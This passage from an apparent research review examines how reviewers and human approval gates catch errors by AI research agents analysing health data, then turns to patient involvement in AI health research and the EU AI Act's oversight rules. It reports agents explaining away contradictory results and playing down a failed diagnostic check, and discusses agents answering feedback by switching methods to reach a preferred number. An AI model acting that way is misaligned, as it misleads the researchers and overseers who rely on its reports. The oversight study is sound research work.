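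## What reviewers can and cannot see in AI-run biomedical analyses

In the few studies closest to such a trial, AI research agents analysed real health data and experts then reviewed the results. These studies show more about which errors a reviewer could notice in a finished report, and which are visible only in the code or the original records, than about how many errors reviewers catch.

### An eye-disease analysis, run again by an agent

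*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) describes a test by researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital. They gave an agent data on 7,802 eyes with wet age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision and is treated with eye injections. Another team had already published an analysis of these eyes in *JAMA Ophthalmology* and released its data and code, so the researchers could compare the agent's figures with that team's.

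The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran in three Anthropic products that give it different amounts of independence. In nine of the 27 runs, it only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received the study's aims, wrote its own statistical analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it received a finished plan and only had to follow it. One of the 18 analyses in the last two groups failed completely.

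One part of the study measured how long it took an eye to reach 70 letters on a standard sight chart. The reference analysis included 5,978 eyes, but seven of the nine runs in which the agent wrote its own plan included only 5,794, because the agent had used a strict inequality in the entry rule, like "more than" instead of "at least". If the kidney team wanted patients with at least two years of records and the code required more than two, it would exclude everyone with exactly two years and still run normally.

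Losing 184 eyes barely changed the results. The median time to reach 70 letters stayed at about two years, and in five of the seven runs the concordance matched the reference to three decimal places. Concordance measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, which here is roughly the share of pairs of eyes in which the model correctly predicts which eye will reach 70 letters first. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A reviewer who looked only at the main results would have found nothing wrong. Missing the mistake would have mattered little in this case, but the same mistake could matter more in a small study, or in one where the patients at the boundary are unusual.

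Repeating the analysis didn't expose the error in two of the three products, because they made the same mistake in every run. A team that ran the agent three times as a precaution would have been reassured by the matching results. When the researchers asked in separate sessions, the model could retrieve the published figure of 5,978, but it never used that figure to check its own count.

In one run, an error raised the concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. The analysis divides each eye's follow-up into intervals, with a row of data for each, to track things that change, such as the number of injections so far. This run used Python instead of R and cut the intervals too finely, which produced 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. In the report, the error looked like a more accurate model. To find it, a reviewer would have to know roughly how many rows to expect and check the number in the run log.

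The same run also concluded that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time, the opposite of what one would expect. The agent called this paradoxical and carried on. An eye specialist would probably have questioned the claim from the report alone, but would have needed to see the code to tell whether the result was real or caused by a bug.

The finished plan excluded the number of injections from the main statistical model and gave the reason. The agent included it anyway in every run that used the interval structure. In the reference analysis, an eye that started with five more letters was about 43% more likely to reach 70 letters at any given time. Of the eight runs that completed the finished plan, four put this figure at 22% to 26% and the other four got it almost exactly right. An estimate of 26% looks plausible, so a reviewer would have to compare the formula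 in the code with the plan to notice the extra variable.

Approving the plan is therefore not enough. Two of the best plans led to some of the worst code, and the vaguest one led to the correct group of eyes. With only nine plans this could be chance, but a hospital whose only decision gate comes after the plan could miss errors in the code. All nine plans proposed a safeguard against immortal-time bias, the statistical name for the two built-in years in the kidney comparison, but the kidney specialist would still have to check that the code included it.

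A detailed plan prevented some errors. When the plan stated the entry rules explicitly, seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes.

The agent's text nearly always matched its own logs, so software that compared the two would have passed almost every run. A clinician rated eight of the 17 written summaries satisfactory on every criterion and found minor problems in seven. The other two contained errors that could mislead a doctor. One was the reversed finding about starting vision, and the other was an unsupported claim, when checked against the reference analysis, that one drug was better at getting eyes to 70 letters.

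### Reviewers who had the answers

The reviewers in the eye study knew that the answer should be 5,978. A researcher with six years' experience compared the agent's numbers with the reference and searched the code for the cause of any difference, and an author of the original study confirmed the results. The kidney specialist would have no reference number. The eye study therefore shows what kinds of error an agent makes, but not how often reviewers without a reference would catch them. It also doesn't report how long the checking took, although the researchers warn of a substantial "verification time-tax".

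The reference analysis had faults of its own. Its statistical model assumed that each factor's relative effect stayed constant over time, but several important variables violated this assumption when the researchers tested it. The original code also treated two eyes from the same patient as unrelated, which usually makes a result look more certain than it is.

The agent repeated both faults. In the original runs it never tested the assumption, and only one run mentioned it. When the researchers later told the agent to run standard diagnostic checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. The kidney team could get most of this benefit by writing the checks into its plan. But the study judged correctness partly by agreement with the earlier researchers' analysis, so a reviewer who relied on that comparison would have approved any mistake the two analyses shared.

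Reviewers cannot see some omissions even with a perfect reference. A third of the research questions the agent proposed were about whether patients had completed their first course of injections, which was a prominent yes-or-no column in the data. Only the most independent of the three products suggested studying ethnic differences in vision, and the data lacked the information on social circumstances that such a study would need. Someone reviewing a finished analysis of injections would have no reason to think of that missing study.

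The test covered one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned by hand. Hospital records are usually messier.

### Experts who redid the work

Edison Scientific's Kosmos can work on a single research question for up to 12 hours. It writes an average of 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers per run, so nobody could review all of its work. For their paper *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues instead took 102 statements from three of the system's reports and asked scientists whether each was accurate. The scientists didn't see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to repeat the analysis in their own way or search the literature themselves.

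Reviewers judged 79.4% of Kosmos's statements accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on published papers, but only 57.9% for those that combined the two into an interpretation. The percentages imply only 19 interpretations, of which 11 were accurate, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 80%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos did badly on interpretations because it tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

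Redoing the work is a better test than reading the report, because the agent's code can't lead the reviewer into the same mistake, although a mistake that both make will still go unnoticed. A typical Kosmos report describes three or four discoveries, each with about 25 claims, so at this error rate 15 to 20 claims would be wrong, and a reader wouldn't know which. Each discovery rests on eight or nine separate agent tasks. If they were all data analyses, and each took a person two hours, as Mitchener and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper, repeating all the tasks behind one report would take 48 to 72 hours.

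The tested version also had no way for a scientist to step in during a run, so all human judgement had to come before or after it.

### What OpenScientist's evaluators noticed

OpenScientist is a free system whose code anyone can inspect. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) describe both its mistakes and its successes in *OpenScientist*. In one test, it analysed data from 325 people to see which blood test best predicted whether a brain scan would show amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. It picked the same blood test as a separate human analysis. The team checked every script against the reported results and found complete agreement.

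Reaching that result took ten runs. At first, the agent read blank cells as zeros, so it counted people with no scan result as having no amyloid. It treated duplicate records as different people. It took its threshold for a positive scan from the literature instead of the study's own plan, and it applied its conclusions to all participants although it had data on only some of them. None of these errors would have created a mismatch between the script and the report. The team found them by running the analysis repeatedly and auditing it, and knowing the study well helped.

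In other tests, experts could see the problem in the report itself. One analysis compared brain cells with and without the tangles typical of Alzheimer's disease. An expert who recalculated the results got almost the same numbers, but criticised the agent for basing part of its explanation on a statistically significant difference of only about 1% in one gene's activity. The agent also used a standard method that didn't account for all the cells coming from just eight donors, much as the eye analysis had ignored that two eyes could come from the same patient. This time the agent mentioned the limitation, but it didn't propose a better method.

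OpenScientist had proposed four hypotheses about how multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, develops from its early stages. In the most informative test, the team asked it to check them against two new datasets. As a control, they had secretly shuffled the disease stages in one dataset so that the labels no longer matched the patients. The agent found 6,653 gene differences in the real data and 582 in the shuffled data. It detected that something was wrong with the shuffled dataset but did not identify the problem.

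The experts' reading of this test deserves some doubt. The agent rejected one of its earlier hypotheses because the biggest change in gene activity came at the first step towards cancer rather than a later one. Roberts and colleagues call this a genuine biological insight, partly because the same pattern appeared in both datasets. But a pattern that survives shuffling can't count as biological support, because something else, such as the number of patients in each group, might have produced it. They describe the shuffled test as a success for the system in their results section, but acknowledge in their discussion that some hypotheses still had statistical support in that test.

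*An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature Medicine* in November, describes the outcome more cautiously as a weaker signal in the shuffled data. It also reports five expert-evaluated case studies, including a blinded comparison in which the system, using a prespecified method, agreed with an independent human analysis. This result is stronger evidence than the ten-run Alzheimer's test because nobody could adjust the instructions after seeing the answer, but it is only one comparison. None of the case studies measured how many errors a reviewer would find without a second analysis, or whether scientists do better research with the system than without it.

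A biologist who worked with another system had to look beyond statistical significance for a similar reason. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an agent that tested hypotheses about paralogs, genes that arose as copies of a common ancestor. The agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, and some of the families made no biological sense. AI auditors that later reviewed the work found the problem. The biologist compared supervising the agent to supervising a new graduate student, who could carry out a well-defined analysis but needed direction and sometimes made bad assumptions.

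Ifargan and colleagues built data-to-paper, a platform that guides language models from a dataset to a complete research paper. Xi (2026) reports in *Large language models (LLMs) demonstrated the ability to generate accurate research manuscripts* that the platform was reliable on simpler tasks, but that human intervention became critical as the data grew more complex. Ding and colleagues count data-to-paper among the few data-analysis agents whose developers aimed for output that people can verify. Verifiable output matters most for complex analyses, which are also the hardest to review.

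### Three decision gates and fixed code

The studies discussed so far examined finished work. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested whether people and software could prevent failures during a study. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to run complete studies on four datasets: UK Biobank (health and genetic data on about 500,000 people), two Chinese health surveys, and a population register from Qing-dynasty China.

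In half of the 200 main runs, the agents did everything, including writing the code. The other half had two safeguards. Fixed, prewritten code prepared the data and ran the statistics, while the language model handled only reasoning and writing. A person also had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper. The person made the first two decisions before seeing the main results, so an attractive finding couldn't influence them.

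Three experts then judged whether each study was feasible, made a credible causal argument and reported its results consistently. They found critical failures in 72% of runs with neither safeguard and 16% of runs with both. For UK Biobank alone, the figures were 64% and 12%. The gap was widest for the Qing-dynasty register, at 88% and 16%, perhaps because the model's training data contained little like it.

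If the person at a gate withheld approval because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a successful "containment" rather than a failure. They don't say how many runs ended this way, but 35 of the 100 runs with safeguards lacked a credible causal argument, and only 16 counted as failures. At least 19 weak studies therefore didn't count against the system. Gatekeepers presumably refused some of them, and the agents may have toned down their claims in others.

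The 16% figure is an estimate of how much flawed work gets past the safeguard, which is a reasonable way to judge it, but it doesn't mean that the other 84% of runs produced sound research. The scoring also favours gates, because the system without them had no way to refuse anything. A gatekeeper who rejected every study would have a failure rate of zero, so we would need to know how many sound studies these gatekeepers rejected to tell whether they judged well. The experts who scored the runs weren't told which system had produced them, but a record that ended in a refusal would have shown that it came from the system with gates.

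To separate the effects of the two safeguards, Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies on the two health surveys, 20 for each combination of safeguards. The table shows the share that failed.

| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the agent | 45% | 70% |

Each safeguard seems to help, but the evidence for fixed code is stronger. Of the 40 runs with fixed code, 11 failed, compared with 23 of the 40 without it. Of the 40 runs with human gates, 13 failed, compared with 21 of the 40 without them, a difference that could more easily be due to chance. Among the runs with fixed code, adding gates reduced failures from 7 in 20 to 4 in 20.

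Gates cut failures by 25 percentage points when the agent wrote the code and by 15 when the code was fixed. Zhu and colleagues see a tentative sign that gates and fixed code strengthen each other. If anything, the figures suggest the opposite, as you would expect if the two safeguards prevented some of the same failures. With 20 runs in each group, neither interpretation is secure.

The team didn't record how long people spent reviewing at the gates, what they looked at or whether different people would have made the same decisions. In one example, an agent compared rural people with city dwellers to find out whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation. This comparison is fair only if inflammation was following the same trend in both groups before the scheme began. The fixed code ran a standard test, which clearly showed that it wasn't. The AI reviewers at first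 played the problem down and suggested ways around it, but later treated it as serious. The person at the last gate refused to approve the paper.

In this case, software found the flaw, and the human contribution was to act on it. That was valuable because the agents had been inclined to explain the problem away, but it is different from an expert noticing something that no test had flagged.

The paper includes a mathematical model of how researchers should divide their attention between a gate and general supervision. The gate's best share in the model rises with the logarithm of the number of candidate results an agent generates, so each doubling adds the same amount. If the agent generates few candidates and general supervision is effective enough, the best share is zero. The experiment doesn't test whether this division is best, because nobody varied or measured how much attention the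 gatekeepers gave.

### Why reviewing the output alone fails

In Zhu and colleagues' study, experts recorded a data-processing or coding error as the main problem in only one of the 100 runs without safeguards. In the eye study, the same model dropped 184 eyes in seven of nine runs and put an unwanted variable into most of its formulas. The tasks differed, and Zhu and colleagues' experts named only the most serious problem in each failed run, so smaller coding errors may have gone uncounted. But the eye researchers also had a reference to compare with, and without one, Zhu and colleagues' experts may have been unable to see such errors.

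A report contains only a small part of an analysis, and many analyses can lead to the same report. For example, the main results were the same with 5,794 eyes as with 5,978. Other errors change the results but leave them believable, or even make them look better. The table shows where a reviewer could have found some of the errors.

| Fault | What a reader of the report would see | Where a reviewer could find it |
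|---|---|---|
| 184 missing eyes | A plausible number of eyes and normal results | The entry rule in the code |
| Inflated concordance | An unusually accurate model | The number of rows in the run log |
| Unwanted injection variable | A believable effect of starting vision | The formula in the code, next to the plan |
| Blank scan results read as zeros | More people without amyloid | The original data file, next to the code |
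| Genes grouped by name | Statistically significant results | The rule for making the groups |

Feedback on a report can also fail to fix the problem. Suppose the kidney specialist tells the agent that its estimate looks too high. The agent could find the coding error, but it could also choose another method that gives a lower number, or add a paragraph explaining why the high number makes sense. The eye-study agent gave this kind of explanation for its reversed result. The OpenScientist team got better results because its feedback addressed the cause. The team told the agent how to treat blank cells and removed the duplicates from the data.

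Reviewers who see only results also tend to investigate the surprising ones. If the kidney specialist expects a drug to work, they will probably notice a coding error that makes it look useless but may miss one that makes it look effective. Over many projects, the errors that remain would be the ones that agree with what experts already believe.

Access to the code and logs lets reviewers find these faults, as it did for the AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested, but nobody can read 42,000 lines carefully. The eye researchers recommend focusing on a few places where agents tend to go wrong: who is in the study, which variables are in the formula, how many rows the data has at each stage, and whether the direction of each effect makes medical sense. They also advise teams to state the exact boundaries in the plan, name the programming language and require standard diagnostic tests. Following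 this advice might reduce the essential reading for the kidney project to a few pages. But the list is based on one agent's mistakes, and another agent may make different ones.

### What would settle the question

The eye study has already produced some of the material for a better test. Its 17 completed analyses contain errors that an agent made by itself, which avoids the doubts about planted errors. Researchers could ask biostatisticians who have never seen the reference to find what is wrong with each analysis. One group would work without the code and run log, a second would have both, and a third would also have the short list of places to check. Each person should review only one analysis, since anyone who found the missing eyes once would look for them again.

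The reviewers might look up the published answer, so a larger test should use unpublished hospital data. Two teams would first analyse the data separately and resolve their differences, so that one team's mistakes are less likely to end up in the reference answers. The teams should also answer some of the questions without AI and submit those analyses to the same reviewers. Otherwise we would learn how often the agent goes wrong but not whether it is worse than the people it replaces.

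Testing the gates requires a different design, in which independent experts score every study before it reaches the gatekeeper. The researchers could then count how many flawed studies were approved and how many sound ones were refused. Several gatekeepers would judge the same studies, and the researchers would record how long each took. Most of the cost would be the experts' time rather than producing the studies, since a run in Zhu and colleagues' experiment cost at most $1.50 and took less than half an hour.

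One group of studies should pass through an automatic gate that blocks any study failing a standard diagnostic test, as the insurance study did. If the gate stopped as many flawed studies as people did, and blocked no more sound ones, the main remaining reason for a human gatekeeper would be that someone has to take responsibility. If people also stopped flawed studies that had passed every test, supporters of expert sign-off would have the evidence they now lack.

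## What patient and community involvement has changed

The case for sharing decisions with patients rests partly on the factual claim that involving them changes the research. Evidence for this has to include a specific decision, such as whose records to include or what to measure, that changed after patients gave their views. A clearer leaflet or a friendlier meeting isn't enough.

### How common involvement is

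Most published studies of AI in health don't mention patients taking part. Under the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models, researchers should report any patient and public involvement. Reviewers who apply the checklist usually find little reported. In *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* (2026), a review of models that predict flare-ups of a chronic lung disease, one of the 13 studies reported involvement. Eight of the nine studies in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (2026), on software that extracts data from breast cancer reports, didn't mention it. None of the studies in *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer* (2025) mentioned it either.

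*Community-engaged artificial intelligence research* (2024) searched more widely, with similar results. Of about 10,880 articles on AI in healthcare, it found 21 (0.2%) that described community involvement. Even that figure overstates participation, because all 21 took data from community settings, most often from existing datasets, and having a record in a dataset doesn't give a person a say in the research.

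These percentages measure what papers report, and some teams may have consulted patients without mentioning it, especially before the checklist existed. Studies that involve doctors and nurses also have incomplete reporting. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), a review of how clinical staff help to develop such software, found that selective reporting often hid how much influence the staff had.

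The closest evidence on which research steps involve patients comes from outside AI. *Patient engagement strategies in digital health interventions for cancer survivors* covers seven studies. Five involved patients in developing the research proposal and three in analysis and interpretation, but none in data collection or quality assurance. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials* cites a survey of health researchers in which only 12% had involved patients in data analysis and 28% in choosing which treatment to compare a new one with. Involving patients in topic selection, recruitment and sharing the results was more common. So patients tend to take part near the start and end of research, while AI research agents do most of their work on the steps in between.

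### AI-Multiply

AI-Multiply is a publicly funded English project that applies AI to routine health records to study people with several long-term conditions who take many medicines. In *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research*, Thompson, Bartle and colleagues (2025) evaluated one of the project's two patient groups, which began with 30 members from across the UK. Most had been involved in research before.

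The researchers asked members early on what AI should predict. The answers differed from the researchers' own plans in most parts of the project.

| Part of the project | What members wanted | What researchers worked with |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Records linked across pharmacies, dentists and specialists | The health records they could obtain |
| Predicting illness | Quality of life, periods of wellness, early signs of decline | Hospital admissions and deaths |
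| Finding patterns of disease | Side effects and what it is like to have several conditions | Clusters of diagnoses over time |
| Imitating trials with existing records | Independence and fatigue | Prescriptions and readmissions |

Because of limits in the data, the researchers' preferences usually prevailed. According to the project's log, patients' priorities were quality of life, periods of wellness and independence, none of which was in the data. Members were surprised at how fragmented the records were. A researcher working on the imitation trials worried about sounding negative because so many of the members' ideas were impossible to carry out.

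The team responded with a traffic-light system that showed which suggestions the records could support. This was more honest than appearing to agree with suggestions and then ignoring them, but it only explained a decision that had already been made. The kidney project would face the same difficulty. A patient who asked the team to measure whether people stay well enough to work would probably get a red light, because somebody chose the records before asking any patients.

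#### Meetings with junior researchers

The committee that ran the involvement work, which included patients, came to suspect that its members were talking to the wrong people. They had mostly met senior staff, but a PhD student pointed out that junior researchers chose the models and interpreted the results from day to day, often without anyone else noticing.

Between May and November 2024 the committee therefore held 12 one-hour online sessions. At 11 of them a junior researcher presented unfinished work. Reynolds, Mountain and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting everyday decision makers in research*, report several changes that followed:

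- One researcher added lifestyle factors to an analysis, especially smoking and heavy drinking.
- Another was using language models to predict patients' health. A member asked what advantage they had over existing risk scores, and the researcher undertook to test the models against those scores.
- A third changed an analysis of chronic kidney disease after members discussed the difference between kidneys that decline with age and kidneys that are diseased.

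These are research decisions, and the last two affect whether the results are right. A complicated model can look impressive but do no better than a simple score. An agent that treats every fall in kidney function as disease could mislabel many healthy older people. But a competent statistician would also have asked for a comparison with a simple score, and a kidney specialist knows that kidney function often falls with age. Members may have raised points that expert review would have raised later, when changing the analysis would have taken more work.

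Other sessions changed less. A doctor studying whether AI could choose psoriasis drugs spent more than 40 minutes answering questions, mostly about the disease, and never got past the slide with the research question. She reported no immediate change to her methods. About 19 members had been attending each session, and the committee afterwards limited attendance to ten. In another session, a member questioned the definition of "multimorbidity" (having several conditions at once), but the researcher had taken it from the project's clinicians and didn't have the authority to change it.

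Two members also joined the weekly data meetings, although some researchers had resisted this. The involvement lead picked them because one knew about AI and the other about data, so the patients closest to the technical decisions were among the least typical. Thompson and colleagues consider the arrangement a success, and the two members later helped with papers and grant applications.

### Tower Hamlets, Manchester and Peel

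AI-Multiply set up its other group to reach people whom research panels usually miss. A local charity invited 22 residents of Tower Hamlets, a poor borough in East London. None had been involved in research before, and six spoke no English. At six workshops in July 2023, with an interpreter present, the group drew maps of their bodies, made collages and clay models, and tried an AI image generator. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* (Remfry, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody dropped out.

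The residents listed many research priorities, including poor housing, early-onset diabetes and the effect of needing an interpreter at the doctor's. Like the other group, they wanted AI to predict periods of health as well as illness. The agreement between two such different groups suggests that this interest extends beyond a single panel.

Remfry and colleagues describe the effect of patient and community involvement on AI models almost entirely as what researchers can or will do. They plan to use some of the priorities as research questions and to check how models perform for different ethnic groups. The paper documents no completed change to a model, although it appeared more than two and a half years after the workshops.

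One of the residents' complaints could still matter to the analysis. They said they struggled to get appointments with a general practitioner and often went to the emergency department instead. If a researcher treated gaps in the general practice records as periods of wellness, some of those gaps would belong to people who were ill but couldn't get an appointment. A programmer who had only the records could easily miss this.

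The clearest documented change comes from Manchester, where researchers planned to use language software to extract information from doctors' notes about cancer patients. Because such notes are hard to anonymise completely, the researchers considered using only notes at least two years old, to lower the risk of identifying people still attending the clinic. They then held a two-hour meeting with nine cancer survivors and carers, who objected that the limit would exclude people and could bias the results. *Data, dialogue, and design* (Oyewusi, Vasquez Osorio and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team widened the range of dates.

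The objection changed a decision, and it was partly scientific, since treatments change and old notes may not reflect current care. But the change also gave the researchers more data, which made the request easy to grant, and the nine participants were accepting a privacy risk on behalf of many other patients. They disagreed about consent. Six thought the existing national research opt-out was enough, while three wanted people to be able to refuse this particular project. Oyewusi and colleagues also cite an earlier citizens' jury of 18 people, who were more cautious about sharing free-text notes than other medical data.

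*Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health* (Abejirinde, Itanyi and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop on two diabetes models in Peel, a region of Ontario with high rates of the disease. Researchers had built and tested both models before the workshop, one to predict who will develop type 2 diabetes and the other to predict complications. Participants discussed principles for involving the community in putting the models to use, and ranked trust first and equity second.

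No change to a research decision is documented. Of the 30 people present, six were patients or carers and two came from community organisations, while 12 belonged to the project team and three to its funder. The ranking, in which 23 people took part, therefore can't be treated as the community's own. The participants dropped "early engagement" as a separate principle because they thought other principles covered it. Abejirinde and colleagues acknowledge that patients did not help define the problem or develop the models, and plan to set up a community advisory group for the next stages.

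### Every Cure

Patients could have more influence if they proposed the hypothesis. Every Cure, a US non-profit, uses AI to score how likely existing drugs are to work against diseases they weren't approved for, much as the kidney agent would. Its co-founder David Fajgenbaum, a doctor, has Castleman disease, a rare and dangerous immune disorder. He studied his own blood samples and went into remission on sirolimus, a drug developed for transplant patients.

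Patients, doctors and researchers can suggest a match between a drug and a disease to the organisation. Its medical and scientific staff then examine promising matches, whether they came from the AI's scores or from a person, and decide which to pursue. They consider the strength of the evidence, how badly patients need a treatment, and whether a trial or other further work is practical.

Patients' right to propose treatments could still be valuable. An AI system scores drugs from existing knowledge, so it may overlook a rare disease that few people have studied. A patient with that disease might have noticed an improvement while taking a medicine for something else. Fajgenbaum's case is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because he was a medical researcher as well as a patient. A better measure would be how many patient suggestions reached a trial after the AI had ranked them too low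 for anyone to examine.

### Recruitment, relevance and error

Evidence from medical research in general is firmer, but it is mostly about recruitment. Crocker and colleagues pooled 19 studies in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention in clinical trials* (2018) and found that involvement raised the odds of enrolment by 16%. If 30 of every 100 people invited would join a trial without involvement, about 33 would join with it. The confidence interval ran from 1% to 34%, so the true effect could be close to nothing. Some of the projects also made other changes, which may explain part of the gain.

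The effect appeared much larger when the people involved had lived with the condition under study. This finding came from an exploratory subgroup comparison, so the estimate is not reliable, but it justifies a better test. There were too few studies to tell whether involvement kept participants in trials.

*Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials* (Treweek et al., 2018), another review from the same year, is less encouraging. It found that developing information leaflets through extensive testing with potential participants raised recruitment by only about one percentage point, which could have been chance. However, testing a leaflet is a narrow kind of involvement, and a patient who helps to reduce the number of hospital visits a trial requires might raise recruitment more.

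None of this carries over directly to the kidney project, which uses existing records and recruits nobody until a trial begins. Patient involvement could improve the project's research question or outcome measure, but there is less evidence for that benefit. In interviews cited by *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials*, some patients had reviewed study materials, but few had helped to shape the research questions or design, and their input had limited effect on a study's direction. The same review describes 126 papers from projects backed by a US funder of patient-centred research. Only 37% reported collaboration or shared leadership, the kind of involvement most likely to change the research question, and 46% reported consultation.

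There is no direct evidence on whether involving patients reduces scientific errors. None of the AI projects above compared the number of mistakes in analyses done with and without patients. The BMJ experiments with planted errors tested professional reviewers, so they can't show what patients would add.

Patient peer review would be a natural place to test whether patient involvement improves research. According to Cochrane's *2025 review tracking and growing patient and public involvement*, every newly submitted review that went to peer review in 2025 also went to a patient or public reviewer. This shows that a large publisher can make the practice routine. To learn whether it improves the reviews, Cochrane would have to choose at random which manuscripts go to a patient reviewer, then compare the published versions with those of the other manuscripts.

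Patients may be able to help catch errors in how a record describes them. The Manchester group warned about typing mistakes in letters, badly transcribed handwriting and missing histories of earlier cancers, all of which the person described is well placed to notice. Patients have no similar advantage in finding faulty code, so a fair test should count errors in the data separately from errors in the analysis.

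### How much influence patients think they have

Patients outside these projects often assume they have no influence. For *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues interviewed 21 patients at a hospital in Basel and 21 professionals who worked on medical AI. Most patients saw AI as unavoidable progress, and some thought they could not affect its development. Several felt too old or too uninformed to judge it, although many used smartphones or smartwatches.

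One patient, asked how to introduce AI, replied, "Is it my right to say?" The patient had never been asked such a question and was glad somebody wanted to know. Some professionals also preferred a passive role for patients, and one would have excluded them entirely.

The interviews were about medical care, not research, and took place between 2021 and 2023, so most predate the widespread use of chatbots. The patients hadn't served on a panel, so their answers show what a hospital should expect when it first invites people to take part. If the kidney team asked for comments and received none, that would not show that patients had no objections.

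People who did take part in AI-Multiply were more positive. In the surveys that Thompson and colleagues analysed, members largely felt they had a strong voice and many ways to be involved. They expressed more doubt in their written comments. One member thought the researchers were willing to listen but was unsure whether they had acted on anything. Another wanted the researchers to explain why they had rejected suggestions. Some members said an hour was too short or that other people talked too much. Feeling heard has some value, but members can't tell whether a suggestion had any influence if they never learn what happened to it.

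### Projects that assess themselves

Almost all the evidence from AI projects comes from people who organised the involvement or took part in it. The committee that set up AI-Multiply's sessions with junior researchers also commissioned the feedback forms. Eight of the 11 researchers who returned a form said the session would "definitely" influence their work, but the forms went out within a day of the session, so they were predicting. Members returned 31 forms, or about one for every seven attendances. Researchers whose funder expects involvement also have a reason to say it helped.

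A loose definition of success makes the problem worse. Lammons, Buffardi and Marks (2025), who examined reviews of how researchers measure the impact of involvement, counted any effect on people or processes as an impact. That is reasonable for a broad survey, but it means that a researcher becoming a better speaker counts even if the research stays the same. *Evaluation Tools for Patient and Public Involvement (PPI) in Health Research* (Nissen, Karlsson and Nørgaard, 2025) notes that researchers have also complained of lacking robust tools for evaluating involvement.

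Even when a team reports on its own work, others can check whether a decision changed. The Manchester team was considering a two-year limit but dropped it after meeting nine people. AI-Multiply kept logs as the work went on, and an ethnographer attended the sessions and checked notes against recordings. These teams also published their disappointments, which they would have left out if they had only wanted to please a funder. Thompson and colleagues conclude that it remains an open question whether involvement improves the impact of research. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* (2026), a trial of ways to explain AI to people having surgery, states that public contributors did not alter the outcomes or the analysis plan.

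This reply gives good grounds to believe that some decisions changed after patients spoke. But it can't show that they changed because the speakers were patients, since a colleague from another department might have made the same suggestions. It also can't show that the research improved.

### A randomised test of involvement

To separate these possibilities, a funder could recruit 120 teams that plan to use AI research agents on health records. Each team would first deposit a plan stating its question, patients, outcome measure and main variables. The funder would assign the teams at random to three groups of 40. One group would discuss its plans with a panel of patients, and another would spend the same number of hours with outside doctors and statisticians. The third would only have extra time to revise.

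Every team would then deposit a final plan. Assessors who didn't know which group a team was in would compare the two versions and distinguish changes in substance from changes in wording. If 20% of teams made substantive changes after working alone and 50% did so after meeting patients, 40 teams in each group would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

To judge whether a change improved the plan, other patients with the same conditions would read both versions, without knowing which came first, and choose the study they would rather see done. Statisticians would check both for errors. Because agents can repeat an analysis with little effort, each team could also run both plans on the same records to see whether the change affected the finding.

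At least some of the teams should join the trial before they apply for data. Remfry and colleagues point out that researchers must apply for public health data before a project starts, and that approval can take years. If teams had already chosen their records when they joined, patients would face the same limits as the members of AI-Multiply, and a disappointing result might reflect only how late patients became involved.

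## Who can stop or redirect a research project

A randomised test of patient panels could show whether research teams change their plans after hearing from patients, but not what happens when a team refuses to change them. That depends on who has the recognised authority to pause, reject or end a project, rather than only advise on it.

Rules can give people several levels of influence over a research project. If the rules require consultation, the research team must ask for people's views but may reject them. If people have a vote, a majority can overrule them. A veto lets one person or group block the project even if everyone else supports it.

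### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reverse or disregard an output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles cover most of the four conditions for effective review, but neither mentions time.

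An overseer can therefore veto the machine's actions, but not the research itself. If the kidney specialist halted the agent, the hospital could restart it the next day with a different overseer. Article 14 gives patients no role.

Much medical research falls outside the Act, which exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A hospital that built the kidney agent only for research could use this exemption. A commercial agent that also writes emails and plans holidays probably couldn't. But Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to that agent either, because searching old records for a promising drug isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It might apply later, if a company turned the finding into software that recommends treatments. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), also expects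 most uses of AI in developing and monitoring medicines to fall outside the high-risk requirements.

The duties do not apply yet, even to high-risk systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry body, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14.

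### Guidelines for drug development and trials

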